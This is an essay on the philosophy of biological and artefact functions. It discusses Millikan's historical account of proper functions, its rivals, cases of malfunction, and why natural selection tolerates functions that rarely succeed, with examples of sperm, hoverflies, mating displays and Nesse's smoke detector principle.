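# Proper functions: historical success, typical performance and the purposes of artefacts and trained systems

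## What it means to say that something has a function

A thing's function is what it is for. Hearts are for pumping blood, the pineal gland is for secreting melatonin, and can openers are for opening cans. Biologists, doctors, engineers and everyone else make statements like these all the time, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what makes them true. The answer matters because it is hard to say that a thing has failed without some idea of what it was for. This applies to organs, tools, words and, more recently, computer systems that acquire their abilities through training.

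A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan (1989) starts from such cases in *In Defense of Proper Functions*. She describes a can opener that will not open a can but is still a can opener, with the function of opening cans. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, and a mating display may attract no mate, yet pumping is still the heart's function and attracting a mate is still the display's. Performing a function therefore cannot simply be what gives a thing that function.

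### Side effects

A healthy heart raises a different problem, because not everything it does is its function. It pumps blood, makes a thumping sound, takes up room in the chest and adds to the body's weight. The sound is as regular as the pumping, and doctors find it useful, but hardly anyone would call it the heart's function rather than a side effect. We can't distinguish the two by counting how often each occurs, because a beating heart always produces both.

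Many writers on functions use a distinction that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew in 1984 and illustrated with his son's toy. A blog post, *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017), reproduces one of his descriptions of it. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs, with smaller holes in each disc further down. A good shake sends the smallest balls to the bottom, the next smallest to the level above, and so on. Balls of the same size also have the same colour. The smallest are black in that description and green in Sober's book *The Nature of Selection*. The example is meant to show that the toy sorts the balls by size and that their colour makes no difference.

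Suppose the small balls, and only the small balls, are green. "The small ones" and "the green ones" are then both correct answers to the question of which balls reached the bottom, so there was selection *of* both. But the balls reached the bottom because they were small enough to fit through the holes, so there was selection *for* being small and none for being green. A small ball painted pink would still have fallen through, and a large green one would not have.

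Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, states the distinction for living things. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason. A useless trait can therefore spread because it accompanies a useful one. This can happen when a single gene affects two traits (pleiotropy). *From Toys to Games* presents Sober's toy as a way of understanding such cases. Ancestral animals whose hearts pumped also had hearts that thumped, so there was selection of both traits, but selection for pumping only.

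Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, doubted that nature contains facts of this kind. If two traits always occur together, he argued, only two things could make it true that selection was for one and not the other. One is a Mother Nature who chooses with a purpose in mind, and no such agent exists. The other is a set of laws about which traits are fitter, and Fodor thought there were none. No law makes big creatures fitter than small ones, for example, and the world has plenty of both. Sober replies that "selection for" is a causal notion, so causal facts are enough to settle what was selected for. Fodor accepts that the toy's mechanism settles which property matters (though he misdescribes the toy as a filter for round and square marbles). Sober asks why mechanisms in nature should be different.

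Sober also thinks Fodor looked for the wrong laws, ones that leave out the environment. Biologists have general results that include it. For example, Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio shows that where mating is random and sons take as many resources to rear as daughters, there will be selection for producing equal numbers of the two over producing more daughters. And if Fodor were right, it would never be true that insect pests underwent selection for resistance to DDT. Sober has the stronger argument, at least on the point that bears on functions.

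The distinction rules out side effects, but it does not leave each organ with a single function. The heart contracts, the contraction moves blood, the blood carries oxygen, and the oxygen keeps muscle and brain alive. Each of these steps helped ancestral animals survive. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan accepts that most biological traits therefore have a series of functions, some more immediate and some more remote, and that there is no such thing as *the* function of a trait.

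### Having a function and functioning as something

A rock on a desk can function as a paperweight, but it does not follow that holding down paper is the rock's function. The rock existed long before paper did. A broken can opener could also function as a paperweight, but its function would still be to open cans.

The two ideas are easy to confuse because English uses the noun "function" both for what a thing does within a system and for what it is for. Clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, and a hydrologist can properly call this their function in the cycle, although clouds are not for anything. Robert Cummins had the first of these uses in mind. His theory of functions concerns what parts contribute to the abilities of a larger system, and he naturally concluded that whatever functions as a pump must be capable of pumping. A heart that can no longer pump does not function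 as a pump, but pumping is still what it is for, in the sense that Millikan wants to explain.

She does not think Cummins's notion is a mistake. In *Biofunctions* she complains that other philosophers still treat her and Cummins as opponents, even though his notion explains how a system works and hers explains why its parts are there.

### Malfunction and the wrong conditions

A desk lamp gives no light if its bulb holder has corroded or if nobody has plugged it in, but it is malfunctioning only in the first case. Malfunction is failure caused by a defect in the item itself. An item without a defect can fail just as completely when its surroundings do not supply what it needs. Millikan makes the same distinction among living things. A deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing but cannot perform it. Other organs have no abnormality but fail because the conditions that supported their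 ancestors' performance are absent.

The unsuitable surroundings can be inside the body. *A domino theory of disease* applies the contrast between dysfunction and environmental mismatch to the body's internal environment and calls the result "somatic mismatch". A healthy heart in a body that has lost most of its blood seems to be an example. The heart cannot circulate enough blood, but replacing it would not correct the blood loss.

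An item can malfunction while it is still operating, as a heart with a leaking valve does when it beats badly. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, treats this as a test for any theory of biological function. The theory must allow a trait to operate and still count as malfunctioning, on grounds that are not arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* cites Davies, who defends a view close to Cummins's and holds that biologists can do without a naturalistic notion of malfunction. This position is consistent but has a serious drawback, since doctors and physiologists would have to describe a deaf ear and a hearing one simply as two organs with different dispositions.

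Philosophers call functions "normative" in a modest sense, so describing something as defective or as having failed is not a moral criticism. A norm, as Millikan uses the word, is any measure from which actual things can depart, such as a numerical average. The "proper" in her term "proper function" comes from the Latin *proprius*, "one's own", and does not imply approval. Calling a thumbscrew defective because it will not tighten, for example, does not imply that anyone should want it repaired.

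### What puts a broken thing in its class

Many ordinary nouns, such as "thermometer", "kidney", "greeting ritual" and "adverb", group things by function. Any of these groups can have defective members, which Millikan insists are still full members. A monograph may be a borderline case of a book without being defective. A can opener with a snapped blade is defective but still fully a can opener, so something must make it subject to the standard it fails to meet.

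A broken can opener's resemblance to working ones does not explain why it is still a can opener. A piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one, and scratches left on a rock by a glacier are not a word, even if they happen to spell "green". Nor is resemblance necessary. An inventor may build a can opener on an entirely new principle, unlike any opener before it, and the device may be a can opener even if it never opens a can. Millikan recalls Christopher Robin, in the children's stories, who has made a brake for a train and calls it a very good brake that hasn't worked yet. The remark is funny because he calls the brake very good, not because he calls it a brake.

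If resemblance will not do, three other candidates remain.

On the historical account, an item's function is an effect of earlier items in its lineage that helps explain why the item exists.

On Christopher Boorse's account, the main version of the statistical view, the normal function of a part is what parts of that type typically contribute to survival and reproduction within a reference class, such as members of a species of the same sex and age group.

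On the capacity account, a function is something that the item can do, or reliably tends to do, now.

All three give the same answer for a healthy human heart, but different answers for things that are broken, rarely succeed or are new. Some theorists combine two of them and require both a history of selection and reliable performance.

### What sort of definition is at stake

Which of these accounts is best depends on what a definition of "function" should achieve. Millikan distinguishes three kinds of definition. In a stipulative definition, a writer states how they will use a word. A descriptive definition gives the criteria people use when they apply the word. Philosophers who practise conceptual analysis look for descriptive definitions, usually as sets of necessary and sufficient conditions. A theoretical definition states what a thing really is, whether or not the people who talk about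 it know this. "Water is H2O" and "gold is the element with atomic number 79" are theoretical definitions. Millikan offers a theoretical definition of function, in the sense in which pumping is the function of the heart.

Whether a definition of "function" is descriptive or theoretical affects which objections count against it. William Harvey described the function of the heart in the seventeenth century, more than two hundred years before Darwin. Several philosophers, including Boorse, took this to show that the meaning of "function" cannot involve natural selection, since Harvey knew what he meant and had never heard of it. This is a serious objection to a descriptive definition, but it fails against a theoretical one, for the same reason that the chemical account of water isn't refuted by the fact that people talked about water before they knew of hydrogen.

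Invented cases also lose much of their force. Imagine that scattered molecules come together by accident and form an exact double of a living person. Something in the double's chest pumps blood, but it has no ancestors and nothing designed it, so on Millikan's definition it has no function. To many people this seems plainly wrong, because they think that if the original heart is for pumping, its exact copy must be too. Millikan accepts the result and compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which fools people who know what "gold" means. She argues that an organ's complexity and apparent purposefulness are signs of a function but not what having a function consists in, much as turning litmus paper red is a sign of acidity but not what acidity consists in. These signs are reliable in the actual world because nothing nearly as complex as a human body has ever come about without the right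 sort of history.

Actual cases could refute Millikan's definition. Jade turned out to be two chemically different minerals under one name, and she allows that "function" might have turned out the same way. She claims instead that organs, purposive behaviour, tools, words and many customs share the kind of history her definition describes. A real class of things that plainly had functions but lacked that history would count heavily against her.

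Other defenders of the historical account doubt that it needs this protection. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Karen Neander (1991) argues against Millikan that conceptual analysis has an important role in the philosophy of science, and that the theory can answer its critics even when judged as conceptual analysis. But she analyses biologists' concept of function, not the general public's, so Harvey's contemporaries do not settle the matter for her either. Millikan puts less weight on the comparison with water in *Biofunctions*. There she treats "proper function" as a technical term justified by its usefulness, and calls argument over the one correct analysis of function pointless.

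That later position is easier to defend, but it also claims less. If "proper function" is only a useful technical term, then Boorse can have his own term for what parts typically contribute, and the two accounts need not disagree. They are rivals only if both are trying to say what it is for a heart to be for pumping. The comparison with water doesn't by itself favour history either, because a defender of typical contribution or of present capacity could also offer a theoretical definition. Millikan thinks Cummins's account is probably best read as a theoretical definition of "functions as". The comparison may excuse a theory from having to account for the accidental double, but any theory must still get the diseased heart right.

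## Millikan's definition of a proper function

On Millikan's view, roughly, a diseased heart is for pumping because the pumping of earlier hearts helps to explain why it exists. The full definition takes up two chapters of her book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), since it has to exclude many things that plainly have no function but also exist because of something that they, or things like them, did earlier.

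### The leak that nobody can mend

The American philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that Z is the function of X when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. For example, animals have kidneys because kidneys remove waste from the blood, and that removal is a consequence of their having kidneys. Wright meant the formula to cover tools as well as organs.

Boorse replied in 1976 by imagining a scientist whose laser draws chlorine through a rubber hose. The scientist notices a break in the hose, but before he can mend it he breathes in the escaping gas and falls unconscious. Anyone who came to repair it would presumably collapse too. The case meets both of Wright's conditions, because gas escapes as a result of the break and the break remains as a result of the escaping gas. Yet nobody would say that the break is for letting out gas.

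Millikan has a different complaint about Wright. She finds his "because" obscure. He denies that "X is there because it does Z" means that X is there because things like X did Z in the past, and she can't see how a truth about what X does now could cause X to be there now. This seems fair, but a properly historical "because" would not exclude the leak. The break is there at noon because it let out gas at five to twelve, which is ordinary causal history. Millikan's definition excludes the leak because it gives functions only to copies and to the products of things that already have functions.

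### Copies and families

*Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* defines copying strictly. *Meaning naturalised* (2019), a handout for a philosophy of language course, lists the three conditions. The copy shares properties with the original, a law explains why it shares them, and the copy's properties depend causally on the original's. A photocopy meets all three. If the page on the glass had read "cow" instead of "cat", the copy would have read "cow" too. Two screwdrivers from one production line are copies of a prototype but not of each other, since a change to one would have made no difference to the other. Millikan calls a set of items that descend by copying from the same original a first-order reproductively established family.

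Genes are copied from parent to child, but hearts are not. If a surgeon replaces a valve in a woman's heart, the children she has afterwards will not be born with the new valve. Some of the copied genes have the function of producing hearts, and similar items produced in this way form a higher-order family. The definition therefore applies twice, first to the genes and then to the hearts.

An item can belong to a higher-order family without being a good specimen. It belongs if the mechanism that makes such items produced it in a way that approximates, "in some (undefined) degree", the way that led to success in the past, which Millikan calls "Normal" (with a capital N) because it figures in the explanation of those successes. She leaves the degree open on purpose, and thinks there may be no sharp answer to whether something is a malformed eye or only "a glob of misplaced organic matter on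 the forehead".

The break in the hose is not a copy of an earlier break, and nothing with the function of making breaks produced it. It belongs to no family, so it has no function. Some historical theorists think that requiring copying excludes too much. The philosopher Justin Garson would also give functions to things that merely last longer than others in the same population because of what they do. A single break belongs to no population, so it would still have no function. But in a building full of leaking pipes, poisonous leaks could outlast harmless ones because they make plumbers faint. Garson counts things as a population only if they affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. The leaks might meet that condition, and so have a function, because a plumber who faints at one pipe won't get to the next. Millikan's account avoids this problem because leaks do not produce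 copies of themselves.

### The three clauses

Suppose that an item m belongs to a family whose members inherit a character C, such as a shape or a structure. In Millikan's definition, m has the effect F as a direct proper function if and only if:

1. Some of m's ancestors performed F.
2. C correlated positively with F over a set S, which contained those ancestors and also other things that lacked C. The correlation held partly because C directly caused F in the ancestors.
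3. One legitimate explanation of why m exists refers to this correlation, either because it led directly to the copying of m or because it explains why the family multiplied.

A positive correlation here means that F was more frequent among the things in S that had C than among those that lacked it. In symbols, P(F | C) > P(F | not C).

The peppered moth, a standard example of natural selection recounted in Sullivan-Bissett's *Malfunction Defended* (2017), fits all three clauses. Before 1850, pale lichen covered the tree trunks near Manchester. Pale moths were hard to see on it, and birds ate the dark ones. Industrial soot then killed the lichen and blackened the trunks, and the population went from 99% pale to 99% dark by the end of the century. For a dark moth that hatched near Manchester in 1900, C is its dark colour, F is escaping the notice of birds, and S contains its dark ancestors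 and the pale moths that lived alongside them. Suppose 60% of the dark moths escaped notice and 30% of the pale ones did. Then C correlated with F, and the correlation helps explain why this moth has dark wings. Rates of 6% and 3% would also have satisfied the second clause, so a trait can have a function that most of its bearers fail to perform.

The first clause rules out functions for complete novelties. When a trait first appears by mutation, it has no function of its own, however useful it is.

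The second clause requires direct causation, which rules out traits that merely accompany the one responsible for the effect. Blood that carries oxygen well is red, but its redness does not carry the oxygen. Millikan explains the clause using Sober's distinction between selection for a trait and selection of it.

The rest of the second clause requires S to include things without C, which prevents the definition from assigning functions to the stages of a cycle. Rain fills the lakes, water evaporates from them, the vapour forms clouds, and the clouds produce rain. Today's clouds are there partly because earlier clouds rained. As Millikan points out, the rough idea of a lineage that continues because of its members' effects fits every stage of any cyclical process. But a correlation needs negative cases as well as positive ones. There were no competing clouds that left fewer successors because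 they failed to rain, so raining is not a proper function of clouds.

Clouds arguably fail the test of copying as well, because a cloud's character does not depend on that of earlier clouds. The requirement of actual rivals seems to matter more for living things. Human shoulders stop clothes from falling off and so help to keep people warm. To decide whether this is one of their functions, we might ask whether people without shoulders would have left fewer children. Millikan thinks this question has no determinate answer, because the answer depends on what people would have had instead of shoulders. If some actual ancestors had lacked shoulders, there would be a definite alternative for comparison.

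Supporters of the weak etiological theory drop this requirement. They require only that a heritable trait contributed to the fitness of ancestors by doing F, whether or not any ancestor lacked it. An organ that never competed with an alternative can then have a function, which is an advantage. But they must then explain what "contributed" means without a comparison. This may be easy for the heart, since physiologists can trace each step from its beating to the animal's survival. It is harder for behaviour like the tail-chasing of kittens, which Millikan discusses in another context. If nearly all kittens chase their tails, then nearly every cat that reproduced did so first, and we cannot tell from that whether it helped.

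The heart's structure causes thumping as directly as it causes pumping. Only the third clause excludes thumping as a proper function, since hearts did not multiply because of the sound.

Cummins objected to this style of explanation. He argued that an organ is present because of the animal's genetic program, which is due to mutation and not to anything the organ does. Millikan replies that nothing has only one cause. If a trait made the difference between life and death for even some ancestors, it helps to explain why their descendants exist, and so why the descendants' traits do. This reply is right, and it is why the clause requires only one explanation among several.

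The clause does not specify how far back the explanation may reach or how much the effect must have contributed to it, and Millikan is not strict about either. A human infant dropped into very cold water stops breathing and goes into a kind of hibernation. Selection may well have favoured this response, perhaps in ancestors that were not yet human. It hardly ever saves anyone now, but Millikan is content to say that it still has a function. For vestigial traits that can no longer do what they once did, she is sympathetic to Peter Schwartz's proposal to count only effects that the trait still sometimes has. She refuses to set a minimum contribution to fitness because she thinks no theory needs one.

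Neander's 1991 definition is shorter than Millikan's and applies only to organisms, so it leaves out words, customs and tools. A proper function of an item is to do what items of its type did to contribute to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in spreading their genes, through their own offspring or those of relatives). This contribution must have caused natural selection of the genotype that the item expresses. Neander's definition gives much the same results as Millikan's for hearts and kidneys.

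### Functions that vary with the circumstances

An effect can be described narrowly or broadly, and Millikan's definition doesn't settle which description gives the function. She takes an example from Sober, in which fruit flies that live under heat stress for many generations evolve thicker skins. The skins would keep out cold as well as heat, so their function could be protection against heat or insulation in general. She agrees with Sober that it is insulation, because the skins would work the same way against both. She adopts the descriptive generality requirement, a rule that a function should have the most general description that fits how the thing works.

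The rule matters most for things that do something different each time. An adding machine gives 10 for 7 and 3, and 138 for 59 and 79. These are not separate functions, because the machine does the same thing each time, which is to produce the sum of the numbers it receives. (A machine that looked up every answer in a stored table would be an exception, since no general principle would explain its successes.)

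A mechanism has a relational proper function when its function is to produce something that bears a certain relation to something else. Millikan's standard example is the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in a chameleon's skin. Its function is to match the skin's colour to whatever the chameleon is sitting on, and so to hide the animal from predators. The example assumes that chameleons change colour for camouflage, though Roloff notes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that real ones may do so partly or wholly to signal to one another.

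When the chameleon sits on something brown, the mechanism has the function of turning the skin brown. Millikan calls this an adapted proper function. It is the relational function applied to these particular circumstances. It lasts only as long as the chameleon stays there, and it need not be an adaptation in the evolutionary sense.

The brown colour also has a function, which is to hide the chameleon. This can't be a direct proper function, because the pattern on the skin is not a copy of earlier patterns. As Kingsbury explains in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, it may be a pattern that no chameleon has displayed before. The colour has a derived proper function, which it gets from the mechanism that produced it.

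Roloff gives an exact definition. A product has F2 as a derived proper function if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The mechanism that made the product has both F1 and F2 as proper functions.
2. The mechanism performs F2 by first performing F1.
3. The mechanism made the product in a way that at least approximates to the Normal way of performing F1.

In the chameleon, F1 is turning the skin brown and F2 is hiding the animal. The second condition prevents a product from inheriting all of its producer's functions. A duck's feathers keep it warm and afloat, but they do not do one by doing the other. Only functions further along the same causal chain pass to the product.

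The honeybee's dance is an example of the longer chains Millikan has in mind. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances at an angle that depends on the direction of the nectar. Let *a* be the angle between the dance and the vertical, *b* the angle between the sun and the nectar as seen from the hive, and *c* the angle between the sun and the direction in which the watching bees fly off. In the common honeybee, the mechanism that produces the dance has the relational function of making *a* equal to *b*. It has the further function of making the watching bees fly so that *c* equals *a*. If the mechanism performs both functions, *c* equals *b* and the bees fly towards the nectar.

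Suppose the nectar is 40 degrees to the right of the sun. The mechanism then has the adapted function of producing a dance 40 degrees to the right of vertical. The dance has the derived functions of sending bees in that direction and thereby bringing in nectar. Perhaps no ancestor of this bee ever danced at exactly that angle. Described more generally, though, the dance is not new, because every dance of the species has the function of causing a flight whose direction depends in the same fixed way on the dance's form. Roloff adds that, under this description, the dance belongs to a higher-order family and also has a direct function.

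If a bee dances at 60 degrees when the nectar is at 40, its dance has two conflicting functions. The mechanism that produces it gives it the function of sending bees out at 40 degrees, where the nectar is. As a member of the family of bee dances, it also has the function of sending them in the direction that matches its own form, which is 60 degrees. This conflict seems the right result, since it gives a sense in which the dance is wrong even if every bee that watches it responds perfectly.

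Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, apply the same idea to the brain. Part of the motor cortex may have the function of moving the limbs into whatever arrangement corresponds to its own state, including arrangements that no ancestor's limbs ever took. Products of learning are a more disputed case.

Some critics find derived functions artificial. Garson objects that Millikan first denies functions to things that are not copies and then grants them functions by a second route. Capraru argues that direct functions rest on a history of selection while derived functions rest on the recent activity of a mechanism, so there is no single thing called a proper function. Roloff replies that adapted and derived functions are only redescriptions of relational ones. To say that the mechanism is now for turning the skin brown is to say that it is for matching the background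 and that the background is brown.

The reply works for adapted functions. It is less convincing for derived functions, because these pass from one thing to another. The mechanism is for hiding the chameleon, but we need a further principle to conclude that the brown colour is for anything. Capraru is right that Millikan needs such a principle, but it is a modest one, supported by the same history of selection that gave the mechanism its function.

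### Whether a malformed heart is a heart

Paul Sheldon Davies thinks that biologists do not need the concept of malfunction. He also argues that the historical account cannot allow for malfunction, and Sullivan-Bissett sets out this argument in detail.

Davies states the historical account as a series of conditions on a trait T. Past instances of T did F, and T was heritable. Doing F gave organisms with T an advantage over those without it. This advantage raised their rate of reproduction, so instances of T persisted or spread. He then asks what "T" stands for. For the moths, it might mean wing colour in general or dark wings.

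"T" must mean dark wings, the variant that succeeded. If it meant wing colour in general, pale wings would also be instances of T and would acquire a function through the success of the dark wings that were replacing them, which is clearly wrong. Davies insists that "T" must mean dark wings in every condition, including the last. On that reading, a moth whose wings come out pale through some defect does not have an instance of T. Similarly, a heart that cannot pump lacks the property that selection favoured, so it is not even a defective member of the kind *heart*, and the function of hearts does not apply to it.

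Sullivan-Bissett replies that the argument applies to fewer cases than Davies thinks. A heart that pumped for sixty years and then failed once had the successful property. Davies assumes, without arguing for it, that the heart must keep this property to remain a heart. The argument still applies to hearts that were defective from birth, and she accepts that a historical account should cover those too.

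In a second reply, based on Neander's work, Maarten Franssen argues that selection never required every past instance of a trait to contribute. Dark wings could spread even if some dark moths did worse than pale ones, as long as dark wings helped on average. The "T" in the earlier conditions can therefore already include failures.

I think the best answer in this debate comes from Millikan's rule for membership, which gives "T" a meaning between the two that Davies considers.

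A family contains everything that the relevant mechanism produced in roughly the Normal way, whether or not it turned out well. Pale wings are failed dark wings if they result from an error in making dark ones, but not if they come from a long line of pale moths, since those wings descend from a different variant. We can say without equivocation that the success of good specimens led to the production of both good and bad ones. For example, a publisher may reprint a cookbook because its recipes worked, and a reprinted copy with a smudged page is still a copy of that cookbook.

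Holt-Oram syndrome results from mutations in a single gene, TBX5, and often leaves a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. Under Millikan's rule, an organ with this defect is still a heart, because the genes that build hearts built it by a process close to the Normal one. It therefore has the function of pumping well enough to keep its owner alive.

Neander's formulation works less well for this case. It identifies an item's type partly through the genotype that the item expresses, which works well when the genes are sound and something else disrupts development. In Holt-Oram syndrome the genotype itself is abnormal, and natural selection did not favour the mutated version, so on a strict reading of the formulation this heart has no function. The obvious repair is to treat the mutated gene as an imperfect copy of one that selection did favour. This amounts to deciding membership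 by descent and tolerating some error, as Millikan does.

Sullivan-Bissett thinks that descent alone is not enough to place an item in a functional kind. A person's lungs are also causally connected to ancestral hearts, since the ancestors who passed on the lungs needed hearts to live, but this does not make lungs into hearts. She therefore adds that the item must have one of a set of structural properties, roughly those that result from gene expression within the range of "a reasonable attempt" at producing such an item. It must also descend from items that had such a structure and were selected for doing F. A heart with a hole in it meets both conditions, but a shapeless lump of tissue fails the structural one. This is more specific than Millikan's "undefined degree", but someone still has to decide what counts as a reasonable attempt.

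A deeper source of the vagueness is that every new variant begins as an inaccurate copy of an old one. Judged by its ancestry, the first dark moth in a pale line was a pale moth of the wrong colour. Its descendants became the successful kind only after soot had darkened the trees. So when a mutation occurs, there may be no fact about whether it has produced a defective member of an old family or the founder of a new one. This does not help Davies, because some cases are still clear. A heart with a hole in it, for example, is a defective member of an old family.

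Millikan once called the inability to explain malfunction "a crippling defect" of theories based on present dispositions. According to Sullivan-Bissett, she now thinks that true malfunction is very rare, if it happens at all, and that most failures are due to abnormal conditions. If radiation disrupts the development of a heart so that it cannot pump unaided, Sullivan-Bissett counts the heart as malfunctioning, while on Millikan's account it developed under the wrong conditions. Both agree that it is a heart and that it is for pumping. But if malfunction is as rare as Millikan now thinks, her rivals' failure to explain it is a weaker objection to their theories than she once claimed.

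## How rare success can be and still fix a function

A thing can fail at what it is for without having anything wrong with it. A healthy human sperm has a tail for swimming to an egg, and almost no sperm ever gets to one. Historical theorists use such cases against the idea that a thing's function must be something that things of its kind typically do. The argument is short:

1. Sperm have the function of reaching an egg.
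2. Almost all sperm never reach one.
3. So an item can have a function that items of its kind do not typically perform.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and one genuine case is enough to establish it, but it is narrow. It leaves open whether frequencies matter to functions in some other way, and it does not count against a theory on which a function is something an item could do in suitable conditions.

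### Sperm and hoverflies

The second premise is well supported. *Sperm selection in natural conception* describes a 1992 study of a woman who was artificially inseminated before a hysterectomy. She received hundreds of millions of sperm, and the researchers recovered a thousand or fewer from her Fallopian tubes. If she received 200 million, that is at most one in 200,000, and those sperm would still have had to reach an egg. *Oviduct epithelium interactions* reports that in sows and sheep inseminated at the cervix, about one in ten million sperm reach the oviduct, the equivalent of the Fallopian tube.

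These counts are rough. *Let the female tract choose* notes that they are too low, because most sperm in the oviduct stick to its lining or lie deep in its folds. Even if the human count were a hundred times too low, only one sperm in 2,000 would have reached the oviduct.

The first premise is easier to dispute. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, defends it on historical grounds: ancestral sperm passed on their tails only when they reached an egg. Someone who wanted to keep the link with typical performance could answer that a sperm's function is only to swim, which healthy sperm usually do. Swimming is indeed one of its functions, but swimming that never led to an egg would not have preserved a single tail. Another answer is that fertilisation is the function of the whole ejaculate. That doesn't make success typical either, since most ejaculates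 fertilise nothing. (Boorse has a different reply, which depends on how he describes a typical contribution.)

Millikan's main example in the same paper is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after anything that might be a female, including pebbles, distant birds and midges. The biologists Collett and Land found that he turns through an angle that depends on the position and speed of the target's image on his retina, rather than flying straight at the target. This turn puts him on course to intercept something with a female's size and speed. If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, for example, he turns through 130 degrees.

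A healthy male follows this rule reliably but catches females much less reliably, because that also depends on the wind, on what is flying past and on whether the female is willing. Yet Millikan counts both following the rule and catching females among his biological purposes. She does not count chasing everything of the right apparent size, although he does that very dependably, because chasing birds and pebbles never helped any hoverfly to reproduce. Ranking his behaviours by frequency would therefore put this chasing well above catching females, which is a function.

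### Displays that fail

Millikan also writes, in her 1989 paper, that it is "quite possible" that the typical mating display attracts no mate and the typical distraction display fools no predator. The evidence for the two kinds of display is rather different.

Mating displays often fail. *Multi-modal Analysis of Courtship Behaviour in the Old World Leishmaniasis Vector* reports that 16 of 38 courtships in one species of sand fly ended in copulation. *Courtship behaviour of Phlebotomus papatasi the sand fly vector of cutaneous leishmaniasis* reports 14 successes in 30 for another species. Failure was typical in both, but only slightly more than half of the courtships failed.

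The odds are worse for many males in species that use a lek, a place where males gather to display and females choose among them. In *Female mating tactics in lekking fallow deer (Dama dama)*, observers saw 37% to 45% of the bucks mate in any one year, and ten bucks accounted for roughly half or more of the copulations. *Trade-Offs in Male Display Activity with Lek Size* describes a similar imbalance in most lekking species. These figures are per male, not per display, but if a buck displays all season without mating, all of those displays have failed.

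Distraction displays are a weaker example. A parent bird may pretend to have a broken wing, or run along the ground like a rodent, to draw a predator away from its eggs or chicks. Hohn, in *Observations on the Behaviour of Certain Arctic Birds*, describes travelling in northern Canada in 1955 with a young sled dog that liked to hunt. The dog chased an adult and left the young alone whenever golden plovers or ptarmigan with young displayed to it. Hohn watched only one dog and made many of his observations in passing, but they suggest that such displays can nearly always succeed.

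Low rates of nest survival don't show that distraction displays usually fail. Smith and Edwards (2018), in *Deceptive nest defence in ground-nesting birds and the risk of intermediate strategies*, found that only 12% of white-rumped sandpiper nests and 19% of red phalarope nests hatched at a site in Nunavut. But most of the phalaropes left the nest without any display when a person approached, and a sandpiper could fool one fox and still lose its eggs to another. Smith and Edwards also point out that predators may learn to treat the display as a sign that a nest is near, so its success probably depends on which predator is watching. Whether the typical distraction display fails is an open question, but the argument from rare success doesn't need this example because the sperm case is enough.

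### Why selection tolerates failure

Suppose that an animal loses *c* units each time it uses a response and gains *B* units when the response succeeds, which happens with probability *p*. The units have to measure effects on reproduction, since that is what selection acts on. The average net gain per use is *pB* − *c*, so the response is beneficial on average whenever *pB* is greater than *c*. If the response succeeds once in a hundred uses, *B* is 500 and *c* is 1, the average net gain is 0.01 × 500 − 1, or 4 units. With the same *B* and *c*, the response would still break even if it succeeded only once in 500 uses.

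Millikan (2014), in *The Language - Thought Partnership*, argues that selection often favours a trait for something it does "just often enough". The eye-blink reflex, for example, may well go off more often for things that would have missed the eye than for things that would have hit it. Selection can still favour the reflex because a needless blink does almost no harm compared with an eye injury. Similarly, Millikan notes that a child may keep pestering for things if the parents give in very occasionally. Those rewards come within one lifetime, but there too an occasional success can outweigh many failures.

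The simple condition leaves out what would have happened without the response. If the good outcome would happen anyway with probability *q*, the average gain is (*p* − *q*)*B* − *c*. With *q* at 0.002 and the other numbers as before, the gain falls from 4 units to 3. If *q* is 0.01, the same as *p*, the response makes no difference to the outcome and the animal loses 1 unit each time it responds.

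The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse built this comparison into a rule about bodily defences, which he called his "First Law" in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). A defence is worth using when it reduces expected harm by more than the burden it places on the body. A defence with a high success rate is therefore not worth using if things would have gone just as well without it. A positive gain is also not always enough for a trait to spread, since a response that gains 3 units will lose ground to a rival that gains 5.

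### The smoke detector principle

People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they burn the toast, because missing a real fire would be far worse. Nesse thinks natural selection has set many of the body's defences in the same way, including pain, cough, vomiting and panic. He calls this the smoke detector principle.

In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse imagines an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, which might be a lion. Running away uses 300 kilocalories whether or not a lion is there. If the impala stays, it loses nothing if there is no lion and, on average, the equivalent of 300,000 kilocalories if there is. If the probability of a lion is *p*, the expected loss from staying is 300,000*p* kilocalories. Assuming that running always saves it, the impala therefore does better to run whenever *p* is greater than 300/300,000, or one in a thousand. At that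 threshold, an average of 999 in every thousand flights will be false alarms.

Nesse's numbers are illustrative, and he varies them. In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), the response uses 100 calories and the harm is 10,000, which gives a threshold of 1% and a false alarm rate of 99%. In *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective*, the harm is 100,000 calories, so 999 in 1,000 panic episodes are false alarms. He recalls that he couldn't believe this result when he first worked it out.

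He was right to doubt the 99.9% figure, at least as a figure for all episodes. It holds only for responses to signals that barely justify a response. The impala also runs from louder noises, which are more likely to be lions. If half of its flights follow noises with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a lion and half follow noises with a one-in-ten chance, about 95% of its flights will be false alarms. That is well below 99.9%, but running still saves the impala's life only about one time in twenty.

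The mechanism that sets off the flight is working properly even in these false alarms, because it responds to the odds that a predator is near. The flight has the further function of escaping a predator, which it rarely performs because there is rarely a predator to escape. An impala with better hearing would have fewer false alarms without running a greater risk. Its flight would succeed more often, but its function would be the same.

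Medicine offers examples of functions that persist even when success is rare. Nesse argues that doctors can often block cough, fever or anxiety safely, because the response is often stronger than necessary. But suppressing a cough too much after surgery sometimes leads to pneumonia, so coughing helps protect patients even though many individual coughs could be blocked without harm.

### Raising the chance of success

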